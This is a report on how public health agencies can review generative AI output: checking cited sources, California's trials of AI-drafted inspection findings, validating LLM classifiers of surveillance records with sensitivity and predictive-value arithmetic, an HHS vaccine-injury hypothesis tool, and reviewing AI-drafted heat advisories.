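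### Four checks for a cited claim

A review of an evidence summary has to answer four questions about each important claim.

1. **Does the source exist?** The reviewer searches for the exact title, opens the article on the journal's own site, and compares the authors, year and journal with the reference. A working link is not enough, as the Newfoundland plan showed.
2. **Does it support the sentence?** The reviewer finds the passage or table with the result and checks that the researchers measured what the sentence is about. This would have caught the review that did not test therapy.
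3. **Is the scope right?** The reviewer compares the people, place, period and certainty in the sentence with those in the study.
4. **Is contrary evidence missing?** Someone searches separately for recent reviews and for studies with the opposite result, and asks a specialist who did not write the summary.

A program can do much of the first check by looking up each article's identifier and comparing the titles and authors. The second and third checks need someone who can read a study. The problem that the fourth check looks for may not show up in the summary or its sources. Deep research tools do not remove the need for this check, and the CDC warns that they cannot replace a traditional literature review.

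The MAHA report's claim about asthma needed all four. The commission wrote that "an estimated 25-40% of mild cases are overprescribed", and cited a paper by Farber called "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma". (Oral corticosteroids are strong anti-inflammatory drugs.)

When NOTUS searched Google for the title, the only result was the MAHA report. The claim fails the first check, so a reviewer would send it back to the author, who must then find real evidence or delete the sentence.

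The government found a real paper by Farber on prescribing to children with asthma in a managed care programme under Medicaid, the public health insurance mainly for people with low incomes. It also removed the percentages and wrote that there is "evidence of overprescription of oral corticosteroids for mild cases of asthma". This version passes the first check and, at least loosely, the second, because Farber confirms that the study found overprescribing. A careful reviewer would still look up how the study defined "mild" and "overprescription".

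The new sentence fails the third check because it gives no place or date and appears in a section about American children in general, although the study covered one programme in Texas and used data from 2011 to 2015. Before the correction, Farber had told NOTUS that applying the results to the whole country in 2025 would take "a tremendous leap of faith".

The fourth does too. Farber told NOTUS that asthma drugs are both overprescribed and underprescribed, and that undertreatment was common in the 1990s. The report covered only overprescribing. A health department that relied on it might urge doctors to prescribe less and so leave some children without drugs they need. A reviewer could check every footnote in the section and still miss the omission, but one call to an asthma specialist would probably have revealed it.

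A version that passed review might read: "A study of one Texas Medicaid programme, with data from 2011 to 2015, found overprescribing of oral corticosteroids to children with asthma. Undertreatment also occurs." The second sentence would need its own source. Together, the two sentences give much less support to the section's title, "American Children are on Too Much Medicine".

### Why a read-through is not enough

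Reviewers sometimes miss errors that are visible in the finished text, such as a contradiction or an odd number. But even a perfectly attentive reviewer could not have found the faults in the asthma claim, or most of the others above, without checking the sources. Claims that sound right, such as the one about stressed respiratory therapists, are especially easy to approve.

Outsiders publicly exposed the false citations in the MAHA report, the Newfoundland plan and the grant notices, but only after publication. By then, officials may have acted on the claims. A minister who reads an AI-written summary and not the studies has no separate basis for a decision, so the summary is a principal basis for that decision under the federal test. Other agencies may also copy a claim into their own documents, where it will remain after the original is corrected.

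Spot checks can easily miss false references. If 7 of 522 references are false, a random sample of 20 will miss all seven about three times in four, and even a sample of 100 will miss them more than a fifth of the time. The first check therefore has to cover every reference. At two minutes each, 522 references would take about 17 hours. Spending another 15 minutes per reference to check support and scope would bring the total to nearly 150 hours, or almost four weeks' work for one person.

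That is a lot for a health department, but not for a project the size of the Newfoundland plan. At $100 an hour, 150 hours of checking would cost less than 1% of Deloitte's fee. The agency can limit the second and third checks to sentences that contain a figure or support a recommendation, and do the fourth check once for each recommendation. The reviewer records the page or table that supports each claim so a colleague can repeat the check. If there is still too little time, the agency can cite fewer sources. By the same estimates, a short summary with 30 references takes about a day to check.

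## Drafting health facility inspection findings in California

In 2024 California's public health department began testing whether generative AI could help inspectors write their findings about health facilities. A finding is an official accusation that the facility has to answer, so it has more direct effects than an evidence summary, where a false claim does harm only if someone acts on it.

### What a finding sets in motion

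The California Department of Public Health licenses and certifies more than 15,000 health care facilities and agencies, and it received nearly 52,000 complaints about them in 2024, according to its *Center for Health Care Quality 2025-26 May Revision Estimate* (2025), a budget document. Inspectors visit periodically and after complaints. Most are nurses, though the California Hospital Association (2025) notes that the department also employs consultants such as physicians and dietitians.

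Inspectors interview people, read records and watch how staff work. If they find that a facility has broken a state or federal rule, they record it on form CMS-2567, the "Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction". CMS stands for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which pays for much of the care in these facilities. Each deficiency cites a rule and gives the evidence that the facility broke it. The California Department of Public Health's *Complaint Investigation Process* also lists severity and scope among its steps, meaning how bad the problem is and how far it extends.

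A psychiatric hospital, for example, has ten days to submit a plan of correction, and the department sends the plan back until it is acceptable. The department can fine the hospital up to $75,000 for a first violation that puts patients in immediate danger and up to $125,000 for a third. It can also revoke the hospital's licence. CMS can fine nursing homes for each day they break federal rules. Facilities can appeal, so the department describes the inspector's report as "a rigorous legal document".

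An unsupported finding can therefore cost a facility money and damage its reputation. A missed violation can leave patients in danger, and it is less likely to be noticed because the facility has no reason to point it out. The person who complained may appeal but probably doesn't know what was in the inspector's notes.

### Thousands of pages, some of them handwritten

Sanford, who heads the department's technology integration branch, describes how inspectors work now in a September 2025 slide presentation, *Generative AI in Public Health*. Their evidence consists of handwritten notes, scanned documents and photographs, sometimes thousands of pages for one case. Finding every violation takes "encyclopedic knowledge of statute". Drafts go back and forth between inspectors and supervisors, who correct the grammar and check that the text meets documentation standards. Sanford also lists strengths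 of this process, such as that inspectors have expertise and talk to patients and staff without any technology in between.

Under the proposal, AI would digitise the file, find the rules that the facility may have broken and help write the form. According to the budget document, the tool would go through the evidence and suggest which rules to cite, and the inspector could accept, delete or edit each suggestion. Once the inspector was satisfied, the tool would write a first draft of the report.

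### How far the trials got

In May 2024 the state chose two companies, Accenture and Ignyte Group, to test their tools during a six-month period. It paid them $1 each, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). Sanford reports that the trials used only public, synthetic or de-identified data.

Sanford quantifies only one result, the accuracy of converting handwritten text. One company combined optical character recognition, which identifies letters by their shape, with an AI model that interprets images, and reached about 97% accuracy. The other company used character recognition alone and got less than 80%. Sanford also reports positive user feedback, appropriate citations and accurate drafts, but gives no figures for these, for missed violations or for time saved.

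In 2025 the department requested $8 million to develop a first working version. It wrote that the tool's drafts "can withstand legal challenges". The trials could hardly have shown this, because nobody would send a real facility a finding based on synthetic records. The money was to come from an account funded by fines on health facilities. The department could spend it only after the state's technology and finance departments approved the product, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Budget Agenda* (2025) for a 20 May health hearing.

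The California State Assembly's *Assembly Budget Agenda* (2025) records the Legislature's concern that the state's AI projects lacked oversight and transparency. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, had recommended requiring a report on the results of the first round of trials.

By September 2025, Sanford listed the funding as on hold, and the department was building basic components itself. The State of California's *California is the home of GenAI* still describes the inspection project as a test. That page may be out of date, since it also describes a tax call-centre tool as a test, and the Governor of California (2025) had announced in April 2025 that the tool was being deployed. None of these documents shows an inspector using AI to write a real finding.

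### The state's risk assessment

State agencies must assess the risk of any generative AI they buy, renew or build. They must also assess free tools if staff enter state data into them. The form for this is the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), known as SIMM 5305-F. Its first part covers the product, the current workflow, the steps AI would support, the kinds of data and the planned safeguards. Officials also rate the harm that would follow if information leaked, if someone altered or destroyed it without permission, or if the system stopped working. These ratings come from computer security, so they cover tampering but not a model's mistakes.

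The form has three risk levels:

| Level | Main criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions that could affect public safety | Medical or investigative records; water treatment ratios |
| Moderate | No such data, but decisions about public services, decisions based on a source no expert has validated, or public-facing or critical systems | Chatbots; coding tools; legal or regulatory advice |
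| Low | No such data, and either no decision or one based on a source that a qualified expert has validated | Grammar correction; summaries; tools that find laws and policies |

The highest level that any part of the assessment produces applies to the whole use, which avoids the problem with averaging in Ashland's matrix.

The state has not published a risk rating for the inspection tool, and completed forms are confidential. On a plain reading of the criteria, using the tool in real inspections would be high-risk. Inspectors review residents' medical records, according to a job notice on a site run by ASPPH, an association of public health schools, so the files contain confidential data. The findings also lead to decisions about patient safety, though the department might dispute that reason because the form's safety examples are water treatment and bridges. The trials could have been rated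 lower because they involved no confidential records.

The form covers the whole business process, which here ends in a citation. An agency that assessed each function separately could reach a different answer, because finding laws and correcting grammar are both among the low-risk examples.

A moderate or high rating leads to a second part with 20 mandatory safeguards, most of them about security and data. The two most important here are that people must verify that the output is accurate and that the agency must be able to provide the same service if the tool fails. Officials also explain how they will detect hallucinations and how someone can correct or appeal an error.

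The Department of Technology defines human verification as one or more people reviewing and validating the output before use. The definition does not specify what reviewers should compare the output with or whether they should look for omissions. The mandatory list is the same for both levels, so a high rating does not by itself lead to closer checking.

The optional safeguards are more specific. For tools that find laws, they include checking each reference against an official source and having a legal expert confirm that it applies. For health data, they include limiting AI to non-critical uses unless it has been extensively validated, and getting patients' explicit consent. Consent would be hard to get in an inspection, since the patient may have dementia or have died.

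### Where AI starts to shape the finding

A hypothetical nursing home case shows what can go wrong at each step. A resident has developed a pressure sore. The care plan requires staff to turn the resident every two hours, but the log has no entries between 10 pm and 4 am. A care assistant told the inspector that the resident was not turned that night because one person was looking after 40 residents. A nurse said that staff did turn the resident but forgot to fill in the log.

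**Transcription.** If the 97% refers to words, a 200-word page of notes contains about six wrong ones, and a 1,000-page file about 6,000. Most will be harmless, and current models probably read handwriting better than those in the trials. But changing "not turned" to "now turned" reverses the evidence. A model that uses context may replace a misread word with a plausible one, which is harder to notice than the obvious nonsense that character recognition often produces. The inspector therefore has to check every passage that supports the finding against the original page. This won't reveal a page that the tool overlooked because it misread "sore", so someone should also check a sample of the other pages against the originals.

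When the tool retrieves rules for a finding, it may suggest one that no longer applies or one meant for hospitals. An inspector can catch this by opening the current text and checking that it covers this kind of facility. A missing rule is harder to catch. If the tool suggests the rule on pressure sores but not the one on staffing, the inspector has no staffing suggestion to accept, delete or edit.

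AI starts to shape the finding at this step. A transcription error can change a fact, but the list of suggested citations influences which violations the inspector considers. If nobody looks beyond the list, then under the federal test the tool's output is a principal basis for not citing other violations. The Ashland County Health Department bans AI from determining inspection outcomes. An inspector who relied on the list alone would come close to breaking such a ban, even if they personally approved every citation.

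The best protection is for inspectors to write down the violations they suspect before they see the tool's list. They have visited the building and may remember a smell or a frightened resident that is not in the notes.

**Selection of evidence.** If the draft leaves out the nurse's explanation, the facility will raise it on appeal. If it leaves out a second resident with a pressure sore, the problem looks like a single lapse, and the department may rate its scope too low. The inspector has to trace each sentence back to the file to find unsupported claims, then go through the interviews and records again to find what the draft omitted.

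An empty log doesn't prove that "staff failed to turn the resident for six hours." An inspector can accurately write, "The log has no record of staff turning the resident between 10 pm and 4 am." Supervisors could look for this kind of overstatement if AI corrected the grammar for them.

### Time saved and violations missed

The department has good reason to want faster reports. At acute psychiatric hospitals, it starts complaint investigations on time but completes less than 5% of its relicensing work, according to the budget document. Missed inspections can leave violations undetected. The department also links the burden of writing to burnout and staff turnover.

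Acute psychiatric hospitals had 1,468 open cases in 2024–25, and a complaint takes an inspector 13 hours on average. The department has not published how much time AI would save. If AI saved two hours per complaint and proper checking added one hour, inspectors would spend 1,468 fewer hours on the 1,468 cases, enough time for about 120 more investigations, an increase of about 8%.

Missed violations could cancel this gain. If inspectors spent 12 hours per complaint instead of 13, but the tool led them to miss one in every 13 violations they would otherwise have cited, they would find no more violations in total. This assumes that all violations matter equally. If the missed violations involve patients in immediate danger, even a much lower miss rate would be too high.

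The tool could also reduce missed violations, since hundreds of regulations may apply and no inspector remembers all of them. The department expects more consistent reports too, which would be fairer to facilities and might lead to fewer successful appeals. But if the tool overlooks a rule, it could miss violations of that rule across the state, whereas an inspector who forgets a rule misses violations only in their own cases.

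The department says inspectors benefit from not having to remember every regulation. This is also a risk, because inspectors who no longer know the rules cannot notice when one is missing, or do the work themselves if the tool fails. Sanford lists the "erosion of professional judgement" among the implications of AI for public health.

Most of the benefit would remain if the inspector chose the citations and main evidence first and the tool then searched the file for violations the inspector had overlooked. The inspector would check each addition against the rule and the original evidence before the tool drafted the text. This order would save less time than starting from the tool's list, but the tool's omissions would do much less harm.

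The department could compare the two orders on closed cases, including some in which the facility won its appeal. Experienced inspectors who had not worked on those cases would first agree on which violations the evidence supports. For each order, the department could then count missed and unsupported violations separately and time the work from opening the file to the supervisor's approval.

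## Classifying and analysing disease surveillance records

AI's work on surveillance records is easier to test than its work on inspection reports, because the model assigns each short text a label, such as "infection" or "no infection", that staff can compare with one chosen by experts. But an agency that uses AI to label 10,000 records a week won't have a person read each one, so its review must rely mostly on testing the system and checking samples.

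### The UK tests

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) ran a broad set of such tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) gave 16 tasks to 11 open-weight models, which an agency can download and run on its own computers. Three of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, tested on 11 of the tasks, did about as well as the best open-weight model.

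The researchers developed each prompt on a fifth of the labelled texts and scored the models on the rest, so they could not tune a prompt to the texts that counted. The best open-weight model overall, Llama-3.3-70B, got these scores without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Does this restaurant review mention a possible stomach illness? | 94% |
| Does this entry in a list of diagnosis codes describe an infection? | 94% |
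| Which country is this place of birth in? | 92% |
| Which foods does this review mention? | 89% |
| Does this sentence claim a cause, a correlation or neither? | 62% |
| What type of contact did this person have with an mpox patient? | 53% |
| Which drugs were involved in the side effect this article reports? | 34% |

For tasks with one label per text, the score is the share of texts the model labelled correctly. The food and drug tasks use an F1 score, which falls when the model misses an item or adds a wrong one.

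The model did well when general knowledge was enough, such as when working out the country from the name of a town. It did badly on long articles and on tasks with special definitions. The mpox answers averaged only 86 characters, but the model had to sort them by a detailed protocol that experts had written for that outbreak. Adding ten worked examples of difficult cases to the prompt improved most models' results by more than ten percentage points. The best result was nearly 80%, according to Harris's personal blog post *LLMs in Public Health*.

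At 80% accuracy, one contact in five would still get the wrong type, and tracers use the type to judge how likely the person is to spread the disease. The answers were also synthetic. The researchers generated them to resemble real questionnaires, which often describe sexual activity. Developers tend to keep that subject out of training data.

These models are old, and current ones would surely score higher. Harris writes that UKHSA is working to deploy models for the birthplace task in tuberculosis screening, where experts look up thousands of places a year by hand. UKHSA's *Advancing Public Health* (2025) describes a system called Janus, which runs models inside the agency's own network so that sensitive text does not leave it.

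### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A single score does not show which kind of error a model makes. Suppose a model searches 10,000 emergency department records for a disease that 100 of the patients have. It flags 95% of the true cases and leaves 98% of the other records unflagged.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 198 | 293 |
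| **Not flagged** | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Epidemiologists use three measures to describe such a result:

- Sensitivity = flagged true cases / all true cases = 95 / 100 = 95%
- Specificity = unflagged non-cases / all non-cases = 9,702 / 9,900 = 98%
- Positive predictive value = flagged true cases / all flagged records = 95 / 293 ≈ 32%

Accuracy, the share of all records with the right label, is (95 + 9,702) / 10,000, or about 98%. Yet two thirds of the flags are false. Accuracy is a poor guide for rare diseases, since a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate here. The F1 score is more informative because it ignores the 9,702 easy records. It combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, which computer scientists call recall and precision:

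F1 = 2 × sensitivity × predictive value / (sensitivity + predictive value) ≈ 48%.

Predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, predictive value would be 84% if 1,000 of the 10,000 patients had the disease, but less than 5% if only ten did. A model that looks reliable at the height of an outbreak may therefore produce mostly false alarms a few months later.

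A later UKHSA study shows how the choice of records affects a model's predictive value. Only about 10% of people with a stomach illness seek medical help, so the agency wanted to know whether restaurant reviews could reveal some of the other cases. Laurence, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Review GIDE*, labelled 3,069 reviews by hand. The best model had a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 93% and a positive predictive value of 88.5%. The predictive value was high partly because the researchers had first selected reviews containing words linked to stomach illness, and more than a third of these described an illness. If only 1% had described an illness, the predictive value would have been about 11%. A keyword search can therefore prevent many false alarms, but it also removes reviews that describe an illness in unexpected words.

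A correctly flagged review shows only that a diner reported being ill. Diners may blame the wrong restaurant, because symptoms can take days to appear. People with higher incomes eat out more, so their illnesses are more likely to show up in reviews. A cluster of flagged reviews is a good reason to inspect a restaurant but not to close it.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the agency does with the flags. In the example with 10,000 records, staff would find 95 of the 100 cases by reading only the 293 flagged records, about 3% of the total. But if software added every flagged record to the weekly count, the agency would report nearly three times the true number of cases.

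Analysts can correct such a count if they know the model's error rates:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that gives (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, or 100 cases, which is correct. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were really 97.5% rather than 98%, the same 293 flags would mean only about 46 cases. An agency would need to know the specificity very precisely before publishing a corrected count for a rare disease.

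### Infections in hospital records

Many of the newer tests concern infections patients catch during care. US hospitals report these infections using definitions from the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network, and specialists usually read the charts.

*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes using a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for wound infections after 5,299 operations at Stanford. The model flagged all 146 infections that specialists had found, plus 1,576 patients without one. Its specificity was 69.4%, and its positive predictive value was only 8.5%. Many of the false alarms involved harmless fluid under the wound, ordinary discharge, or surgery to treat an infection the patient already had.

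Even so, the tool could be useful for screening, because specialists would have to read 1,722 charts instead of 5,299. Miranti and colleagues caution that this may overstate the reduction in work, since the hospital already has software that selects charts for review. The perfect sensitivity also covers only the infections that people had found, so an infection that both the specialists and the model missed would not lower it.

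Other hospitals can't assume they would get the same results. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review, reports that specificity ranged from 35% to 100% and sensitivity from 80% to 100% across four studies of diagnostic accuracy.

Stronger models still have trouble with special definitions. In *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 Thinking the official definitions and 70 invented cases. With a plain prompt, it classified 78.6% of the cases correctly and counted a third of the non-infections as infections. With a prompt that required it to check each rule explicitly, it classified 95.7% correctly and counted 7.1% of the non-infections as infections.

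In one case, a patient with a urinary catheter had 80,000 bacterial colonies per millilitre of urine. The definition requires at least 100,000, but with the plain prompt the model counted the case anyway. A doctor might reasonably treat that patient, but surveillance needs the fixed threshold because otherwise nobody can compare hospitals' rates. Some errors persisted with every prompt, mainly in cases where the rules attribute a bloodstream infection to a source other than the patient's catheter. Alzyood and colleagues expect lower accuracy on real records, which are less tidy than their invented cases.

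Generative AI can also get dates wrong. In *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, Basnet, Mull and colleagues (2026) studied infections of pacemakers and similar implants at Veterans Affairs hospitals. An older machine-learning tool first flagged 334 likely infections among 12,927 procedures. GPT-4o then helped to review a sample of 50 patients with an infection and 50 without. It correctly classified all 100 as infected or not, but sometimes got the dates wrong or linked an infection to the wrong procedure. When Basnet and colleagues counted these errors, sensitivity fell to 82%. Review took 5 to 7 minutes per chart instead of about 25, which would leave time for a specialist to check the dates.

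Existing methods also make errors. McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, looked for 11 respiratory symptoms in emergency department notes. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 91% at a Boston hospital, compared with 45% for the diagnosis codes that agencies often use. At 21 emergency departments in Indiana, the scores were 94% and 27%. An agency that rejected the model because of its errors would be relying on codes that scored much lower.

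### How to check the labels

To validate a model, an agency needs correctly labelled records, but the people who label them also make mistakes. Basnet and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 37% of charts needed corrections after one person had reviewed them. Harris and colleagues dropped a published set of virology questions from their tests after other researchers found problems with its quality.

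McMurry and colleagues used a more reliable method, in which three experts wrote definitions of the symptoms, labelled notes independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed. Reviewers should also work without seeing the model's answer. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (2025), a doctor labelled 303 random admission notes on a screen that showed only the note and a list of symptoms. A second doctor labelled 100 of the same notes, so the researchers could compare how much the model and a doctor disagreed with how much the two doctors did.

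Agencies also have to decide how many records to check. Suppose staff check 300 random records and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. An error rate of up to about 1% is therefore still plausible. When a sample of *n* records contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the Veterans Affairs study, the model correctly ruled out infection in all 50 uninfected patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 6% for the error rate among such patients, and the published interval, which uses a slightly stricter calculation, gives about 7%.

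An error rate of 1% in 10,000 records means 100 errors, as many as there were true cases in the example above. A model that missed all 100 cases would have about a one in 20 chance of passing the check, because 300 random records would contain only about three cases on average.

Staff should therefore check several groups of records separately. A random sample of flagged records shows the positive predictive value. To measure sensitivity, staff can count how many laboratory-confirmed cases the model flagged, although confirmed cases may be easier to recognise than others. They should also read some unflagged records. This may reveal a serious fault, such as the software being unable to open a clinic's notes, but it won't reveal a low rate of missed cases.

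For rare conditions, an agency can build a test set with more cases than usual. McMurry and colleagues selected their Boston notes to include at least 30 examples of each symptom. The predictive value from such a set will be higher than in everyday use, so analysts have to recalculate it using the local frequency of the condition.

### Coding records, writing code and drawing conclusions

An agency that uses AI to code records should validate the model before using it and then check samples regularly. These checks are enough for a weekly count of coughs and fevers, where a few wrong labels hardly change the trend. Labels that affect a particular person need closer review. If a wrong country of birth could keep someone off a tuberculosis screening list, staff should check the uncertain entries and be able to correct the rest later.

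**Analysis code.** A colleague can test and rerun an analysis program written by AI, but the program can still be wrong without producing an error message. For example, an analyst might ask for a program that calculates each county's rate of whooping cough. The draft matches case records to a population table by county name, but the case file has "St. Clair" and the table has "Saint Clair". The program drops that county's cases and calculates every other rate correctly. A reviewer who looks only at the finished map may miss the error, but comparing the number of cases before and after matching will reveal it.

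Before the first use, a second analyst should read the code and run it on a small invented file whose correct answer they have worked out by hand. The file should include awkward records, such as a duplicate, a missing date and a patient from another state. The analyst can then run the code on last year's data and compare the result with the published figures. After that, nobody needs to review the code every week, but any change to it requires the same tests, because an undetected mistake could distort every report for months.

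An agency can also divide the work between a model and ordinary code. Alzyood and colleagues suggest research on combining language models with software that applies fixed rules. In the catheter case, the model would only have to extract the figure of 80,000 from the notes, and a line of code would then correctly compare it with 100,000 every time. Harris and colleagues similarly had a model name a country and used ordinary code to match the answer to a standard list. They also set the models to choose the most probable token at every step so that others could reproduce the results.

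An official might upload 40 outbreak reports to a generative AI tool and ask how many people fell ill in March. A colleague could check the answer only by redoing the count. The official would do better to ask for a table with one row per patient, giving the report and page where each appears. Staff can then check the rows, and a program can remove duplicates and count the patients.

Checking the rows matters because models are weaker at extracting information from long texts, where Harris and colleagues often saw them pick out too many passages. In *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease*, Ni, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the model DeepSeek-R1 to extract events from 346 World Health Organization reports on Ebola. To check its work, two people independently labelled 20 of the reports and settled their disagreements by discussion to produce an agreed list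 for comparison. An agency that does the same should count missed patients and false ones separately, because the two kinds of error can partly cancel out and make the total look about right.

**Causal conclusions.** Ni and colleagues also had the model decide whether one event caused another, merely came before it, or happened in parallel. They guided it with a table of likely relations, such as an outbreak triggering a response, and they state that their method does not replace formal epidemiological research into causes. In the UK tests, the best open-weight model scored 62% on causal claims. It only had to recognise the claim in a sentence, which is easier than deciding whether the claim is true, as an epidemiologist must.

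If a county opens a vaccination clinic in May and measles cases fall in June, the clinic may have helped, but the school holidays may also have begun, or the outbreak may have been ending anyway. Case reports alone cannot show which explanation is right. An epidemiologist has to choose a comparison, such as similar towns without a clinic, and consider what else differed. AI can write the code for that comparison, but the epidemiologist should be able to defend the design and the conclusion without referring to the model's answer.

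### When to validate again

A validation applies to one model, with one prompt, on one kind of record. Laurence and colleagues found that results from two similar prompts could differ by ten percentage points, even for the model most consistent across prompts. A newer model can also be worse at a particular task. In the tests by Harris and colleagues, the next version of a small Llama model was better than its predecessor at extracting diseases (87%, up from 80%) but worse at extracting symptoms (71%, down from 87%).

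The records change as well. A hospital may introduce a new form, or a new disease may cause symptoms that the labelled examples don't include. Official definitions can also change from year to year, so some old labels may become wrong.

The opinion article *Beyond explainability* (Sona, Sanjith and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent audits of surveillance AI before deployment, during operation and after any modification. A small department can do a modest version by keeping a few hundred labelled records that it never uses to write prompts. Whenever the model, prompt, form or definition changes, staff rerun the system on these records and compare the new results with the old ones. They also label some new records every few months, because the original set gradually becomes outdated.

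An agency that runs its own copy of a model, as UKHSA does, decides when to change it, but one that uses a company's online service may get a new version without realising. Its contract should therefore require advance notice of changes to the model.

In surveillance, a change in the model can also look like a change in the disease. If a new version is more sensitive, reported cases will rise in the week the agency installs it. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the rise comes from the software.

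### Hypotheses from vaccine injury reports

HHS is developing a generative AI tool to find patterns in vaccine injury reports and generate hypotheses about harmful effects, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026), a reprint of a Wired story about the department's 2025 inventory. HHS listed the tool as not yet deployed, and it is not one of the two uses the department rated high-impact.

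The previous year's entry, HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, describes a more limited project, which the FDA began in December 2023 to help reviewers search the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) and get customised results quickly. Mother Jones treats the two entries as the same tool, which is plausible, though FedScoop points out that the 2025 inventory has no identification numbers for matching entries across years. The difference in purpose matters for review because staff can check a search result by running an ordinary query on the database, but they cannot check a hypothesis about harm that way.

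The CDC and the FDA have run VAERS since 1990 to detect possible problems with vaccines already in use. Anyone can submit a report, and the agencies do not verify the claims before including them. VAERS can therefore draw attention to rare or unexpected problems. It helped reveal a clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, and heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines, particularly in younger males.

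VAERS reports alone cannot show that a vaccine caused an illness, or how often it does, because they do not include the number of people vaccinated and have no comparison group. Suppose a million adults are vaccinated, and a heart condition normally develops in 1.2 of every 1,000 adults each year. About 100 of the million would develop it within 30 days of vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. VAERS might receive 20 reports of these cases or 80, depending partly on publicity, and neither number would show whether the vaccine had raised the risk.

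There is a good case for using AI here because reports contain free text that simple searches can miss, and a model might connect descriptions that use different words for the same symptom. Finding a rare vaccine side effect a few months earlier could spare people serious harm. Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, told the reporters that language models could detect unknown safety problems. Leslie Lenert, who founded the CDC's informatics centre, was not surprised that HHS would try newer models and said government scientists had used older language software on VAERS for years.

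Goodman also expects many false alerts that skilled people will need to follow up. For example, if a tool tested 10,000 combinations of vaccine and symptom, and chance alone triggered an alert in 1% of tests, it would produce about 100 false alerts even if none of the vaccines caused harm. A language model could add a convincing biological explanation to each one, making it harder to dismiss.

Some experts also fear that Kennedy, the health secretary, would use the tool's output to support decisions against vaccines. He has long criticised vaccines and claims that VAERS suppresses the true rate of side effects. Paul Offit, a paediatrician and former CDC vaccine adviser, called VAERS "a noisy system" meant only to generate hypotheses. Lenert said some people at the FDA were already treating it as more than exploratory. Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's vaccine centre, reportedly claimed in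 a memo, without citing evidence, that the COVID-19 vaccine had caused the deaths of at least ten children. The deaths were described in VAERS reports that FDA staff had already reviewed. HHS did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

These objections apply more strongly to using unconfirmed hypotheses in decisions than to the software itself. Publicity is a risk even before any decision, because people who read about a suspected side effect may be more likely to report it, and the extra reports can look like confirmation. The FDA now also shows VAERS data on a dashboard updated daily. The Association of Immunization Managers expects this to lead to more claims of vaccine injury, despite the disclaimers (*The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*).

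Under a defined review process, no hypothesis would inform vaccine advice until staff had tested it on other data. Reviewers would first read the original reports to remove duplicates and misreadings. Epidemiologists would then write down exactly what they expected to find and look for it in health records that include vaccinated and unvaccinated people. They could not test a hypothesis on the same VAERS reports that had suggested it. The agency would also keep a public list of rejected hypotheses, so that nobody could present the few that remained as the only ones the tool had produced.

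All this takes staff. Goodman warned that after deep cuts at the CDC, the government would need plans and enough people to screen the leads and decide which to study. If the government can investigate 20 leads a year and the tool produces 200, which leads it pursues will matter more than the tool's speed, and officials should have to explain their choices.

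## Health advice to the public: reviewed messages and live chatbots

A health agency can give the public the same advice in text that staff approve before publication, or through a chatbot that writes a new answer to each question without staff reading the answer first.

The CDC says on its website that it sometimes uses generative AI to help create web pages, social media posts, fact sheets and graphics, and that its experts review communication materials before use "in every case". Its research, data and recommendations go through a separate agency review before release.

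It is sensible for scientists to decide what people should do in a heatwave and for whoever reviews the fact sheet to check only that it matches those decisions. But if the model adds its own advice, such as taking salt tablets, a communications officer may wrongly assume that a scientist has reviewed it. The officer needs the approved recommendations open beside the draft.

### A heat advisory from draft to release

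Suppose a county expects temperatures of 41°C from Tuesday to Thursday. An employee at the county's public health agency gives a model the forecast, a list of cooling centres (public buildings with air conditioning) and the agency's approved heat guidance, and asks it for a one-page advisory.

A colleague first compares every date, temperature, address and telephone number with its source, and the health advice with the guidance. They also ring the cooling centres, because the list may date from last summer, and even an accurate copy could send people to a centre that has closed. The colleague then reads the guidance again for anything the draft has missed. If the guidance tells people with heart failure to ask a doctor how much to drink, a draft that tells everyone to drink plenty leaves out advice those patients need.

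The next step is the plain-language edit. McGill (2025) reports in *AI helpful, but must be used cautiously* that communications staff already use AI to put messages into simpler words. Simplifying can change the meaning. For example, "A fan will not prevent heat illness in a very hot room" might become "Use a fan to stay cool", which is easier to read but wrong. The fact checker therefore has to review the text again after the edit.

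A bilingual reader then checks each translation, and an authorised official approves all the versions together. Ashland County's policy also requires a second reviewer for emergency texts, where appropriate. After release, somebody should open the advisory on the website and on a phone, since a text message may cut off the last line. The agency also needs a list of everywhere it has posted the advisory, because if a cooling centre closes on Wednesday, staff have to correct the Spanish text message as well as the English web page.

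McGill describes a guide to this kind of work from Discourse Labs and the National Public Health Information Coalition, an association of health communicators. A working group spent a year on the guide's principles, which staff can use as a checklist. One item is to confirm that AI-generated content cites its sources accurately. The guide also has a policy template for agencies to adapt.

### Checking a translation

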